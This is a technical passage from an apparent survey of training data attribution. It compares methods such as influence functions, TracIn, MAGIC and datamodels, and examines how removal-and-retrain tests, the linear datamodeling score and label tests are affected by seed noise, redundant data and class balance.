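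### Choosing a target and a remedy

Each way of dealing with randomness goes with a different question.

| Approach | Target | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over seeds | Training procedure | How would the average newly trained model change without these instances? |
| Treating the outcome as a distribution | Training procedure | How would the whole range of newly trained models change? |
| Fixing the seed and data order | This model | What would this run have produced without these instances? |
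| Run-specific leave-one-out | This model | What would this run have produced if it had skipped the instance at one particular step? |
| Further training | This model | How would the finished model change if training continued without the instance? |

The simplest remedy is to average scores over seeds. K and Søgaard averaged scores over 20 models and compared them with the average over another 20. On the digits, averaging raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.96 for Grad-Dot and from 0.81 to 0.94 for TracIn. The correlation for leave-one-out effects rose only from 0.24 to 0.60 on the digits and stayed near zero on the letters. This fits the earlier calculation that 20 runs are far too few for a small effect. An averaged score also describes a typical model, so it may explain the user's own model less well.

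### Further training of the final model

Someone who downloads a trained model often can't repeat its training. Wei and colleagues argue that the sensible question in this case is how sensitive the finished model is to an instance, not how much the instance contributed during training. They continue training from the final parameters $\hat\theta$, once with the full data and once without instance $i$, and average the difference over seeds $s$:

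$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\ell(z_q;\theta_{-i}^{(s)}) - \ell(z_q;\theta^{(s)})\big].$$

Subtracting the result of the run on the full data removes the general effect of extra training. All the runs start from the same parameters, so the seed affects only what happens afterwards, such as the order of the data.

Wei and colleagues used 100 seeds for each of 50 or 100 deleted instances and compared the results with several relevance scores. On tabular data, Grad-Dot scores closely matched the results of a small amount of further training, but the match weakened as training continued. Influence functions showed steadier agreement, but it was never as high as Grad-Dot's best. Agreement was much lower for an image classifier and for BERT. Averaging over more seeds improved agreement, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20.

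This test can miss instances that mattered during the original training. For example, a network may learn to recognize an unusual breed from one photograph and retain that ability through many further training steps without the photograph. The measured sensitivity would be low, even though the network would never have learned the breed without that photograph.

### Near-exact attribution for a single run

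If the initialization, data order and all other random choices are fixed, the trained model is a deterministic function of the training instances' weights in the loss. Nguyen and colleagues deleted an instance by setting its weight to zero, which leaves the other instances in their original batches. Removing it from the dataset instead could shift all the later batches.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the derivative of the query's loss with respect to these weights by working backwards through the whole training run. If $f(w)$ is the loss after training with weights $w$, and the original weights are all 1, the predicted loss after deleting a set $T$ is

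$$\hat f = f(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_{i \in T} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=\mathbf{1}}.$$

They tested the predictions by deleting random sets of training instances and retraining with the same random choices. With 1% of CIFAR10 deleted, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of this gap may be because some of the older methods estimate the behavior of an average model and can't predict what is particular to one run.

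The result seems to conflict with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that predictions fade. The main difference is that MAGIC requires smooth training, in which small changes to the weights don't cause erratic changes in the outcome. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, so developers may have to modify them or begin with a few hundred ordinary steps whose data MAGIC can't account for. MAGIC can therefore explain a model trained to meet this requirement, but not an arbitrary finished model.

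Accuracy also falls as more data is deleted, and it was noticeably lower when 20% was deleted. The experiments deleted instances at random, whereas an explanation test deletes those with the largest estimated effects. Such targeted deletions may push the model further from the region where the linear prediction works, so they need a separate check.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and gives an estimated effect for every training instance. For 100 queries, this is the compute of 300 to 500 training runs, roughly what it takes to check one explanation in the worked example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) builds on MAGIC and aims to handle many queries at once.

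Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, ask an even narrower question about a single run. Their run-specific leave-one-out effect removes an instance only from step $t$ and leaves every later batch unchanged. If the run ends with parameters $\theta_M$, the effect on the query's loss is approximately

$$\eta_t \Big\langle \nabla\ell(z_q;\theta_M),\; \Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{M-1}(I - \eta_k H_k)\Big] \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t) \Big\rangle,$$

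where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on batch $k$. The product describes what later training does to the instance's original effect. With a small learning rate, each later step shrinks the effect in directions where the loss curves upwards and enlarges it where the loss curves downwards. TracIn leaves out this product, so it treats each step's contribution as if later steps didn't alter it.

Two identical photographs can have different effects if the network saw one early and the other late, but the influence function always gives them the same score. In a language model with 410 million parameters, Wang and colleagues estimated that influence was high for data seen in a brief period at the start of training, low for data seen during a long period afterwards, and rising for data seen towards the end. These estimates come from the approximation, not from retraining the model without each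 instance.

### Effects on the distribution of models

Deleting an instance can also change how much models' predictions vary without changing their average. Suppose every network trained on the full data gives a photograph a 70% probability of "cat" and 30% of "dog". When networks are retrained without the instance, half give "cat" 95% and the other half give it 45%. The average is still 70%, so a test of the average probability would show no effect, even though half of the networks now predict "dog".

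In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict how the distribution of outputs across all the models that training could produce depends on the dataset. They identify training instances that change this distribution drastically without necessarily moving its mean. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the framework allows several measures of change, including a shift in the mean and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

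Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions from this framework as a limiting case of differentiating through the training steps, without assuming a convex loss. This offers a possible interpretation of the scores in terms of the training procedure, in addition to the local interpretation from the proximal Bregman response function.

Checking a distributional claim still takes many retrained models. Suppose a deletion raises the standard deviation of a query's loss from 0.10 to 0.12. If the losses are normally distributed, reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.01, half the change, takes about 120 runs per condition.

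## Redundant data, group effects and class balance

The removal-and-retrain test assumes that deleting a useful training instance changes the model's prediction. If another instance can substitute for the deleted one, the prediction stays the same, even if it depends on the two together.

A nearest-neighbor classifier gives a query the label of the closest training instance. For example, a query photograph of a cat might have two identical cat photographs at distance 1, a dog photograph at distance 2, and all other training instances further away.

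| Deleted | Closest remaining instance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either cat | Cat |
| First cat | Second cat | Cat |
| Second cat | First cat | Cat |
| Dog | Either cat | Cat |
| Both cats | Dog | Dog |

No single deletion changes the prediction, so every training instance gets a leave-one-out score of zero. These scores are exact, since retraining this classifier adds no noise, but they don't show that the two cats together determine the prediction. A method that returned one of the cats would fail a removal test with $k=1$. Ranking by distance would put both cats first and pass the test with $k=2$.

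Near-copies occur in real datasets. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) showed annotators CIFAR10 test images next to similar training images. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators judged that a training image came from the same scene.

### Adding up individual scores

Most methods score one instance at a time, so researchers need a rule for scoring groups. The usual rule, called additivity, is to add up the individual scores:

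$$R(z_q, T) = \sum_{z_i \in T} R(z_q, z_i).$$

Tailor and colleagues point out that this rule is convenient because the highest-scoring set of size $k$ is the top $k$ instances, whereas finding the most damaging set by retraining would mean trying every set of that size. But the rule ignores interactions, so it predicts an effect of $0 + 0 = 0$ for the two cats.

In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study how to find the set of at most $k$ instances whose removal has the largest effect, and prove that greedy methods based on influence scores can fail even in linear regression. A small example shows how this can happen. We fit a line through the origin, $y = \theta x$, to nine points: two at $(3, 4)$, two at $(1, 7)$ and five at $(1, -2.6)$. The least-squares slope is $\sum xy / \sum x^2 = 25/25 = 1$, so the prediction at $x = 1$ is also 1.

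| Deleted | New slope | Drop in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One point at (3, 4) | 13/16 = 0.81 | 0.19 |
| One point at (1, 7) | 18/24 = 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both points at (1, 7) | 11/23 = 0.48 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 6/15 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both points at (3, 4) | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.86 |

The exact individual effects rank the points at $(1, 7)$ first, but deleting both lowers the prediction by only 0.52. Deleting both points at $(3, 4)$ lowers it by 0.86. If $r_i = y_i - \theta x_i$ is the residual, deleting a set $T$ lowers the slope by

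$$\frac{\sum_{i \in T} x_i r_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} x_i^2 - \sum_{i \in T} x_i^2}.$$

The numerator is additive, but the denominator shrinks as more points are removed. Removing points with a large $x$ shrinks it most, so each of the two points at $(3, 4)$ masks the other's importance.

Recalculating the scores after each deletion helps. In this example, that means deleting a point at $(1, 7)$ first and then one at $(3, 4)$. The resulting drop is 0.60, still less than the best pair would give. Hu and colleagues found that this adaptive approach can also help with classification and neural networks, though it takes more computation.

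Additive scores work better when they come from deleting groups of training instances. Datamodels do this by estimating their weights from models trained on random subsets. Suppose all the training instances except the two cats are dogs, and each instance stays in a subset with probability $\alpha$. The first cat then matters only when the second is missing, so its weight is $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each cat gets a weight of 0.5, and the two weights add up to 1, the true effect of deleting both. With $\alpha = 0.95$, they add up to only 0.1.

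Larger groups are harder to detect. With $m$ copies of the cat, each copy's weight is $(1-\alpha)^{m-1}$, so ten copies get about 0.002 each when $\alpha = 0.5$. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar argument about a photograph of a plane against a blue sky: if most subsets contain plenty of similar planes, a datamodel may give each one almost no weight even though their total effect is large. They expect smaller subsets to reveal the effects of larger groups, but to make it harder to distinguish the effects of a few images on an unusual query. In one case, datamodels fitted on subsets containing 10% of the training data revealed near-duplicates of a test image that were missed with 50% subsets.

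Datamodels also predicted the effect of deleting chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 training images from CIFAR10, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96. Part of this correlation may come from comparing sets of very different sizes. Still, it suggests that summing the weights of individual images can approximate the effect of removing them together well, when the weights reflect the effect of leaving out whole groups.

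### Scoring the set as a whole

Tailor and colleagues avoid additivity by scoring a set directly. Their *information loss* is the increase in uncertainty about the query when the set is missing. To calculate it, they approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a model that gives each prediction a variance. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of the gradients of the network's output. If the variance at the query is $v$ with all the data and $v_{-T}$ without the set, the information loss is

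$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{v_{-T}}{v}.$$

Training on two copies of the query shows how the score treats redundant data. If the variance before training and the noise variance are both 1, the variance at the query is 1 with neither copy, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with both. Deleting one copy therefore gives a score of $\frac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 = 0.20$, and deleting the other as well adds $\frac{1}{2}\ln 2 = 0.35$. The score for deleting both is 0.55, which is higher than the sum of the scores for deleting each copy alone.

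Maximizing information loss is difficult, so Tailor and colleagues also propose *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty from training on the set alone. The first copy now adds 0.35 and the second only 0.20, the reverse of the order under information loss. Information gain therefore favors variety, which is useful for building a small training set but could miss the second of two cats that a removal test must delete. The two measures agree when the assumed noise is very large, but both then depend only on the sum of the squared similarities between the query and the chosen instances, which is again an additive score.

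The removal results were good but mixed. Tailor and colleagues deleted the training examples each method chose, retrained the model and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. They compared information loss, information gain and a faster approximation of information gain with five baselines.

- On FashionMNIST, all three versions changed more predictions than every baseline at every deletion size.
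- On CIFAR10, they also led, but TRAK was very close.
- On RTE, a text dataset, an influence function tended to do best for small deletions, while information loss and information gain became competitive for larger ones.

TRAK and the influence function both use additive scores, so their strong results on the last two datasets suggest that interactions between training examples mattered less there. The comparison also doesn't show how much scoring whole sets helps, because the new methods measure uncertainty while TRAK and the influence function estimate changes in loss.

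A second experiment used a group of instances whose importance was known. For each CIFAR10 class, the researchers added a small pattern to 50 training images and gave them the label of another class, which taught the network to mislabel new images with that pattern. For such new images, they counted how many of the 50 altered training images each method ranked in its top 50. Information loss found all of them, information gain found 97%, and the influence function found 6%. TRAK found 1%, no better than random choice.

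Redundancy could explain part of this failure, since deleting one of 50 similar images probably has little effect. But last-layer cosine similarity found 98.5% of these images while scoring each one separately, so similarity to the query can be enough to retrieve a redundant group, even if the score doesn't account for interactions between images.

### When deletion changes the class balance

Additive scores can also pick too many instances from one class. Tailor and colleagues used several methods to choose 500 CIFAR10 images for training a new network. The network's accuracy was 35.3% with images chosen by information gain, 30.8% with random images, 23.2% with images chosen by the influence function and 15.7% with images chosen by TRAK. Class imbalance caused much of the shortfall. Requiring a fixed number of images per class substantially improved all the existing methods, though they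 stayed below information gain. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) also reports that sets chosen by ordinary influence functions did worse than random ones, and attributes this to missing classes.

In a removal-and-retrain test, class imbalance can make a method look better than it is, because deleting instances of the query's class makes that class rarer. Suppose the model's odds follow the class frequencies. Reducing a class from $n_c$ instances to $n_c - k$ then multiplies its odds by

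$$\frac{n_c - k}{n_c}.$$

Deleting 250 of 5,000 cat examples multiplies the odds of "cat" by 0.95, which would change only predictions that were almost tied. But in a two-class dataset with 1,000 cat examples, deleting 500 halves the odds, so a 60% probability of "cat" falls to 43%. An explainer that returns random cat examples would get credit for this change unless the control also deletes cat examples.

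A same-class control, which removes random instances of the query's class, cancels the shift in class balance only if the whole explanation comes from that class. If the query is a cat and its explanation contains 60 cats and 40 dogs, the control removes 100 cats and no dogs. A control with the same class counts as the explanation, here 60 random cats and 40 random dogs, would fix this.

Even a control matched by class doesn't correct for balance within the class. If the query is a tabby and the method returns 100 tabbies, deleting them makes tabbies rarer, whereas deleting 100 random cats removes only a few tabbies. The method would beat the control even if it chose the tabbies at random. Beating the control therefore shows that the method found a relevant subclass, but not that it found the most important tabbies. A control that deletes 100 random tabbies would test that.

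The other correction is to make every method choose from the query's class. Tailor and colleagues did this, following Singla and colleagues (2023), to reduce the advantage of methods that favor same-class instances. Every method then removes the same number of instances from that class, but the resulting shift in class balance still contributes to each method's result. If 30% of predictions change, some of those changes may come from the class being rarer, and measuring how many requires a comparison with removing random instances from the same class. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may have amplified the effects they measured.

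Restricting the pool also filters out every wrong-class instance, including the outliers that some scores return for many unrelated queries, so a method can do well on this test while its unfiltered explanations are poor. Some of the removed instances support the prediction, such as the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognize a fish, and a method that finds them gets no credit.

### Smaller effects in larger training sets

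Larger training sets tend to be more redundant, so deleting a single example from them should matter less. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, tested this on image generators without retraining a model for every deletion. They trained ensembles of diffusion models, each model on a different half of the training data. Most of the ensembles had 22 models. To remove an image's influence, they switched off all the models that had trained on it. They chose the halves so that at least one model trained on each of the other images always remained.

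They generated an image, then generated it again from the same random noise after removing each training image in turn. They call the largest resulting change the *counterfactual radius*. If it is small, the generated image doesn't depend much on any single training image.

In ensembles trained on 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 images of handwritten digits, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. With 8,192 images, some training images closely matched a generated digit, but removing a match made no visible difference. The same downward trend appeared across 23 ensembles trained on digits, clothing, photographs, faces and artworks. Extrapolating it to 100 million training images gave a radius too small to see.

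The trend was clear when the change was measured pixel by pixel. It was weaker on the four measures designed to reflect visual similarity, and on two of them it wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. To remove one image, the method usually switches off half the ensemble, so part of the trend may reflect closer agreement between models trained on larger halves. A large radius is therefore hard to interpret, but a small one is good evidence that the ensemble didn't need any particular image.

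Dai and Gifford also looked for generated images that didn't change at all when training data was removed. They trained an ensemble on 59,984 black-and-white digits, randomly divided into 190 groups, and removed one group at a time. For 14 of 3,731 generated digits, which they call "unattributable", every pixel stayed the same no matter which group was removed. Each group contained about 316 images, so this result is stronger than showing that no single image mattered. However, each model saw only a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off about two of the 20 models, not half of them.

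"Unattributable" here means that no single source was necessary. Dai and Gifford acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't remove combinations of sources. In the nearest-neighbor example, the "cat" prediction would also count as unattributable, although it depends entirely on two photographs. This matters for Dai and Gifford's suggestion that unattributable images might fall outside existing copyright standards because the model could have produced them without access to any given piece of training data. If 20 websites each supplied a copy of the same drawing, removing any one might change nothing, even if the model could never have produced the image without the drawing.

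A zero removal effect could therefore mean that the instance is irrelevant, or that it belongs to a group whose members can replace one another. Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores can't separate these cases either, since they also compare training with and without a single instance. Deleting the whole suspected group and retraining can separate them. If the prediction changes without the group but not without any one member, the group is the counterfactual explanation. The explanation could still show one cat as an example, but the accurate claim would be that the model relied on cats like this one, not on this particular cat.

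### The linear datamodeling score

The *linear datamodeling score* tests whether a method's scores predict outputs when a large random part of the training set is missing. The evaluator draws $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, and trains several networks on each. Let $\bar f(S_j)$ be the average output for the query, such as how strongly the networks favor the correct class. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores of the instances it contains. The result is the rank correlation between actual and predicted outputs:

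$$\text{LDS}(z_q) = \rho\Big(\big\{\bar f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \Big\{\sum_{z_i \in S_j} R(z_q, z_i)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

This is the random-subset test that Bae and colleagues ran alongside removal-and-retrain, averaging the correlation over many queries.

Removing random subsets of the training data gives a steadier test target than removing single examples. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) compared nine versions of common attribution methods. On neural networks, none did noticeably better than random at predicting leave-one-out effects, but six beat random on the linear datamodeling score, which uses random subsets. The likely reason is that removing a large part of the data changes the output enough to stand out from retraining noise.

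Class balance is also less of a problem. A random half of CIFAR10 contains about 2,500 of the 5,000 cats, and this number typically varies by about 34, or just over 1%. A removal test that deletes 250 cats reduces the class by 5%. A score that identifies only the class can still gain a little from the variation between random halves, but much less than it can from top-$k$ removal.

The linear datamodeling score measures how well a method predicts changes in the output across random training sets. Top-$k$ removal tests whether deleting the returned instances changes the output. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a prediction depends on ten copies of a cat photograph, any one of which is enough to produce it. A random half of the training set almost always contains at least one copy, and the chance that at least one of 100 random halves contains none is only about 9%.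 A method that scored all ten copies at zero would therefore usually get the same linear datamodeling score, but it would miss the ten images whose deletion changes the prediction. Conversely, a method that ranks the most important instances correctly but gives noisy scores to thousands of others can do well on top-$k$ removal and badly on the linear datamodeling score.

The linear datamodeling score also assumes additivity. With only two copies of the cat and $\alpha = 0.5$, the output is the same whether a subset contains one copy or both, but an additive score that credits both copies predicts a higher output when both are present. In this example, the best possible rank correlation for an additive score is about 0.82, even without noise. Hu and colleagues question the metric for this reason. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) cites their criticism and adds a removal test, which compares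 the effect of deleting the 1,000 highest-scoring images with that of deleting 1,000 random ones.

Methods that don't produce additive scores need a test other than the linear datamodeling score. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) doesn't use that score because additivity doesn't hold for its own method or for methods that match image features. For each generated image and each method, it instead deletes the top $K$ training images and trains a new generator from scratch.

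## Whether the tests rank explanation methods alike

Two papers ran both removal tests and tests that need no retraining on the same explanation methods. In both papers, the tests without retraining predicted the effects of removal poorly. If they had predicted those effects well, researchers could skip most of the retraining.

### Six methods and three measures

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the last two layers of RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, to judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a review, such as the food or the service. One model, trained on 11,186 instances from the MAMS dataset, reached 88.3% accuracy. The other, trained on 2,977 comments about places from the sentihood dataset, reached 97.6%.

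They compared the influence function with TracInF, which replaces TracIn's saved checkpoints with three copies of the final model, each moved by one small training step. Each method also has two versions that score a phrase instead of a whole review. The "+" version compares the gradients of a training review with and without the phrase masked, and the "++" version also masks a phrase in the query.

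For 200 queries per dataset, they measured label agreement and the accuracy lost after deleting the instances with the highest pooled scores. They also introduced *semantic agreement*, the average similarity between the query's phrase and the returned phrases. Table values are multiplied by 100.

| Dataset and measure | IF | IF+ | IF++ | TracInF | TracIn+ | TracIn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
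| MAMS, semantic agreement, top 10 | 14.22 | 17.17 | 21.74 | 15.89 | 22.65 | 23.92 |
| MAMS, label agreement, top 10 | 21.63 | 25.66 | 65.41 | 38.20 | 8.60 | 78.03 |
| MAMS, accuracy loss, 20% removed | 9.80 | 5.64 | 3.55 | 9.80 | 11.89 | 16.05 |
| MAMS, accuracy loss, 50% removed | 28.55 | 1.47 | 18.14 | 22.30 | 5.64 | 18.14 |
| sentihood, semantic agreement, top 10 | 4.69 | 4.75 | 22.54 | 3.07 | 0.98 | 26.21 |
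| sentihood, label agreement, top 10 | 53.00 | 41.91 | 61.96 | 55.91 | 18.22 | 66.65 |
| sentihood, accuracy loss, 20% removed | 10.56 | 16.21 | 6.91 | 9.23 | 6.91 | 9.23 |
| sentihood, accuracy loss, 50% removed | 16.21 | 18.53 | 11.05 | 27.83 | 9.23 | 4.58 |

TracIn++ has the highest label agreement on both datasets, but removing half of sentihood by its scores does the least damage of any method. On MAMS, the plain influence function does the most damage at 50% with a label agreement of only 21.63. Rank correlations between the rows make the comparison easier:

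| Measures compared across the six methods | MAMS | sentihood |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement and semantic agreement | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Label agreement and accuracy loss at 20% | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| Label agreement and accuracy loss at 50% | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Accuracy loss at 20% and at 50% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Label agreement for short and long lists | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With only six methods, unrelated rankings would often have a correlation as far from zero as 0.45, so the small correlations don't rule out a moderate relationship. The fourth row is more informative because it shows that, on MAMS, rankings by accuracy loss hardly agree when different amounts are removed. We therefore wouldn't expect them to agree with the ranking by label agreement.

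In three of the twelve cases, accuracy fell less when more data was removed. The drop shrank from 5.64 points at 20% removal to 1.47 at 50% for IF+ on MAMS, from 11.89 to 5.64 for TracIn+ on MAMS, and from 9.23 to 4.58 for TracIn++ on sentihood. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retraining may be an unreliable measure because of its randomness. They did not repeat the retraining to average over seeds, or remove random data to measure how much accuracy would fall after any deletion of that size.

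The test sample may also have been too small. The MAMS losses all differ by multiples of about 2.08 points, or 1/48, as expected if the retrained models' accuracy was measured on only 48 reviews. With the stated 200 test cases, they would differ by multiples of 0.5 points. If the sample was 48, an accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of almost 6 points, enough to reorder most of the methods. The results therefore count strongly against this particular removal test but only weakly against retraining in general.

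### Label agreement below chance

TracIn+ has a label agreement of 8.60 on MAMS, where reviews can be positive, neutral or negative. If the queries and the training reviews have the same label shares $p_c$, a random explainer agrees with probability $\sum_c p_c^2$, which is at least one third for three labels. Random selection can't explain a score as low as 8.60, so something must be steering TracIn+ away from reviews with matching labels.

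One possible cause is a reversed sign. Write $z^-$ for an instance with its phrase masked. Leaving out the sum over model copies, the two scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TracIn}^{+} &= \langle g(z_q),\; g(z_i) - g(z_i^-) \rangle, \\
\text{TracIn}^{++} &= \langle g(z_q^-) - g(z_q),\; g(z_i) - g(z_i^-) \rangle.
\end{aligned}$$

The query's own gradient has a plus sign in the first formula and a minus sign in the second. Both scores are based on influence-function versions that describe the effect of making the phrase in the training review less important during training. If that phrase supports the prediction, the query's loss should rise, which gives a positive "+" score. The phrase in the query should also matter less, which gives a negative "++" score. Sorting both lists in the same direction would therefore reverse one of them. The appendix adds to the doubt, because its formula for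 TracIn+ masks the query's phrase instead.

Agreement could also fall below chance if the method returns the same few outliers for most queries and few queries share their label. This might explain the influence function's 21.63. Checking the bottom ten instances would help distinguish this from a reversed sign, because with a reversed sign most of them should have the query's label.

### Semantic agreement and its circularity

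Zhang and colleagues also conclude that label agreement is too simple, because a label can't capture the meaning of a text. "The service was fast" and "the service was slow" have opposite labels but are clearly related. Their semantic measure represents a phrase by how much masking it changes the model's features. If $h(x)$ is the last-layer embedding of the marker that opens the text, then

$$e(z) = h(x) - h(x^-), \qquad \text{semantic agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(e(z_q), e(\bar z_k)\big).$$

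The main evidence for preferring semantic agreement comes from MAMS, where TracIn+ ranks second on that measure and last on label agreement. But on sentihood, TracIn+ ranks last on both. And if the sign of TracIn+ is reversed, its low label agreement on MAMS is little evidence that the label test is too simple.

Semantic agreement is as easy to game as the label test, because an explainer that ranks training phrases by the same cosine automatically gets the best possible result. The "++" methods also have an advantage because, like the measure, they are based on the difference between a text and its masked version. Zhang and colleagues say the measure matches human judgment better, but they support this with example explanations rather than human ratings.

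Their faithfulness comparison has a similar weakness. They used a single-model version of TracIn++ as the reference ranking, so the comparison can't show that TracIn methods are better than influence functions. The average correlations with the reference were 0.60 for TracIn++, 0.59 for IF++ and 0.55 for a version of TracIn++ that uses late checkpoints.

### Methods that fail the instance test and pass removal

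Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared three similarity scores with five gradient-based ones on two classifiers that used BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained one classifier to predict sentiment, using 6,920 sentences (SST), and the other to predict whether one sentence follows from another, using 10,000 sentence pairs (MNLI). The influence function ranked training instances much like Grad-Dot, and relative influence ranked them much like Grad-Cos. The rankings from these four methods overlapped only modestly with those from simple retrieval by last-layer similarity.

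For each of 50 test inputs, they deleted the top 50 or 500 training instances, retrained the model and measured how much the probability of the original prediction fell. They also ran a version of the instance test on the training sets. L2, cosine, relative influence and Grad-Cos returned the query itself in at least 92% of cases. The last-layer dot product, Grad-Dot, the influence function and representer points did so in at most 1.3%. The table averages the removal results within these two groups.

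| Data and number removed | Random removal | Four scores that mostly pass the instance test | Four scores that almost always fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 50 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| SST, 500 | 0.021 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| MNLI, 50 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| MNLI, 500 | 0.029 | 0.300 | 0.339 |

The instance test is almost useless for predicting removal results here. On MNLI, the two scores whose deletions did the most damage, Grad-Dot (0.446) and the influence function (0.407), almost never returned the query itself.

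The change in class balance is unlikely to explain the large drops. If SST's two classes are about equal, deleting 500 instances from one class multiplies its odds by roughly 0.86, which would lower a probability of 0.90 only to about 0.89. More surprisingly, deleting 500 instances on SST lowered the probability by a similar amount, 0.43 to 0.54, for every score, even though similarity and gradient scores rank the training data differently. Several different sets of instances can apparently each be necessary for a prediction, so a large drop doesn't show that a method has found the one correct explanation.

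The best method also depends on how many training instances are removed. On SST, L2 distance did no better than random removal at 50 instances but was the best method at 500, while representer points fell from best to second worst. Across the eight methods, the correlation between results at 50 and at 500 is −0.50 on SST and −0.17 on MNLI. The results support Pezeshkpour and colleagues' conclusion that simple retrieval is competitive, but they can't support a finer ranking.

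The randomization test ranks the methods differently. The last-layer dot product does best on both datasets, although it fails the instance test. On SST, the influence function and Grad-Dot do worst, with correlations of about −0.29 between the trained and untrained models, although both work well when 500 training instances are removed.

The instance test agrees much better with a test based on a known flaw in classifiers trained on MNLI, which often predict that one sentence follows from another because they share words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took test pairs on which the model made this mistake and measured the word overlap between the two sentences in each training pair that a score returned. The four scores that mostly pass the instance test had a top-1 overlap rate of 0.55 or 0.56, compared with 0.43 or 0.44 for the other four and 0.40 for random selection. Methods do worse on both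 tests when they favor training examples with unusually long gradients or feature vectors.

Retrieval with sentence-BERT, a separate text encoder, did no better than random at finding the overlap, with rates of 0.38 and 0.39. Measuring semantic agreement with an independent encoder's features instead of the classifier's would remove the circularity, but this result suggests that the measure could then miss what the classifier had relied on.

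### Opposite results for the influence function

Yolcu and colleagues ran the label and subclass tests on a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR10. Their own method, DualView, fits a support vector machine to the network's last-layer features and scores instances by their weights in the support vector machine. They later developed DualView into DualXDA.

They added two tests in which they planted the correct answer. In one, they changed 30% of the MNIST labels and 3% of the CIFAR10 labels, then ranked the training images by their total absolute scores over the test set. A result of 1 means all the wrong labels come first, and random order gives 0.5. In the other, they drew a frame and a small square on 30% of one class's training images, so that the network might associate the mark with the class. For each marked test image that fooled the network, an explanation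 method succeeded if it ranked a marked training image first.

| Dataset and method | Label test | Subclass test | Wrong labels | Planted mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence function | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 | 0.000 |
| MNIST, representer point | 0.763 | 0.300 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| MNIST, gradient similarity | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 | 0.977 |
| MNIST, DualView | 0.979 | 0.663 | 0.709 | 0.758 |
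| CIFAR10, influence function | 0.835 | 0.480 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR10, representer point | 0.614 | 0.358 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR10, gradient similarity (compressed) | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR10, DualView | 0.868 | 0.486 | 0.826 | 0.430 |

On MNIST, the influence function is the best at finding wrong labels and the worst at everything else, probably because it favors images with long gradients, as mislabeled images have. Gradient similarity, which divides by the length of the training instance's gradient, shows the reverse pattern. Its score of 0.030 at finding wrong labels is another below-chance result that is informative, since reversing its ranking would give 0.970.

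Yolcu and colleagues' label-test result of 0.835 for the influence function on CIFAR10 is hard to reconcile with the 0.10 that Hanawa and colleagues found on their small CIFAR10 network. The two studies used different networks and calculations. Yolcu and colleagues used only the final layer's parameters and approximated the inverse Hessian with the minimal settings suggested for their software. They suspect that their MNIST result is at chance because that network's final layer has far fewer parameters, but their memory figures cast doubt on this. DualView's extra memory depends on the number of training images and final-layer features, and it was 25.41 MB for MNIST and 21.17 MB for CIFAR10. The ratio of these figures is 1.2, the same as the ratio of the training-set sizes, which suggests that the two final layers had the same number of features.

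The approximation itself is another suspect. It relies on the series

$$H^{-1} g = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \Big(I - \frac{H}{s}\Big)^{j} g,$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor. If $s$ is large and the sum stops early, every term is close to $g$ and the score is nearly Grad-Dot. If $s$ is too small, the terms grow without limit and the result can be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues ran into such an explosion and had to clip the gradients, stop early and shrink the running total. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a large scaling factor for the version covering BERT's top five layers, which could be part of the reason why it resembled Grad-Dot. A poor result for "the influence function" may therefore be a result for one setting of its approximation. Inverting the final layer's Hessian exactly, where it is small enough, would show whether the method or the approximation failed.

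### Telling a bad method from a bad test

The label test and the removal test can rank methods differently without contradiction if the first measures plausibility and the second measures counterfactual effect. For example, the dog image that contributed to the "fish" prediction should fail the label test and pass the removal test. Different rankings are harder to excuse when two measures are meant to support the same claim, as when removing 50 instances and removing 500 rank the methods differently.

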